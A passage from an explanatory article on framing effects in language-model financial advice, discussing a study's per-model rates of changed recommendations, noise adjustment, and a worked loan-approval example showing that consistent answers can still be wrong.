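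They treat the equally weighted figure as their main result, although their analysis plan had specified the other one. The equally weighted figure seems better for comparing frames. Nearly all of GPT-4.1's remaining gap came from the outbreak scenario, which neither figure shows, so readers also need the results for each scenario.

The 22.83% rate of changed recommendations that Zhang and colleagues report for frame-robust prompting is an average over three models. The first column of figures below gives each model's rate without the instruction, and the other two show different ways to reach that average.

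| Model | Without the instruction | If every model improved by a third | If GPT-4o-mini did not improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.5% | 37.7% | 56.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 21.4% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.1% | 9.4% | 6% |

If the last column is right, the instruction nearly solves the problem for two models and does nothing for the third. A bank that uses only one model can't tell from the average which case applies to its model.

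The noise level is an average over the same three models, which matters most for Gemini. Gemini's 14.1% would be about 11 points above its own same-frame disagreement if that was 3%, but only about 2 points above it if that was 12%. The 32.41% for all seven models on the full benchmark is even harder to adjust for noise, because the researchers generated only one answer to each of those prompts.

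### Consistent answers can be wrong

A model that approves every loan has no framing gap and no same-frame disagreement, but it would approve applicants who are unlikely to repay. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can give stable but inappropriate advice. They add that some variation may be justified when a prompt leaves out what the person wants or needs. Most of their scenarios don't specify how much the person values each outcome, so they have no correct answer.

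To measure correctness, a bank needs cases with a known answer. The loan used earlier returns 4% if the borrower doesn't default and has an expected profit of 0.48%. A second kind of loan returns only 3% but is otherwise the same, so it has an expected loss of 0.44%. If the bank wants to approve every loan with an expected profit and no others, it should approve only the first kind.

Suppose a model approves 95% of the profitable loans and 60% of the unprofitable ones under the gain frame, and 75% and 20% under the loss frame. If half the loans are profitable, it decides 67.5% of them correctly under the gain frame and 77.5% under the loss frame, an average of 72.5%. Every balanced prompt in the next table removes the framing gap completely.

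| Where the balanced answers settle | Approves profitable loans | Approves unprofitable loans | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the gain judgement | 95% | 60% | 67.5% |
| Halfway between | 85% | 40% | 72.5% |
| At the loss judgement | 75% | 20% | 77.5% |
| Outside both, approving everything | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In this example, if a balanced prompt leads the model to the gain judgement, the decisions become more consistent but less accurate. With different loans, the gain judgement could be the better one, so the bank can't assume that the cautious answer is correct.

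Studies of people don't predict how a model would answer when given both framings. The medical students who read both survival and mortality figures answered much like those who read only survival figures. Peng and colleagues suggest that readers who see only mortality figures concentrate on the threat of death, while survival figures, with or without mortality figures, let them see an opportunity. But in a trial listed in *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, people who saw survival figures, mortality figures and causes of death were more likely than those who saw only survival figures to prefer adding chemotherapy to hormonal therapy. The information about causes of death may have contributed to that difference.

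Druckman uses people's answers to a balanced presentation as a baseline. To do the same with language models, a researcher needs each model's shares of yes, no and uncertain answers under the gain frame, the loss frame and the balanced prompt. The published results for balanced presentation don't include these shares.

A test should also report these shares by scenario. If balanced answers match the gain judgement for half the loans and the loss judgement for the other half, their average lies halfway between the two judgements, even though no loan received an intermediate answer. For loans with a known correct answer, the test should report wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections separately, because two prompts with the same accuracy can differ greatly in cost. On a $10,000 loan with a 4% return, approving a borrower who defaults loses $4,000, while rejecting one who would have repaid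 forgoes $400.
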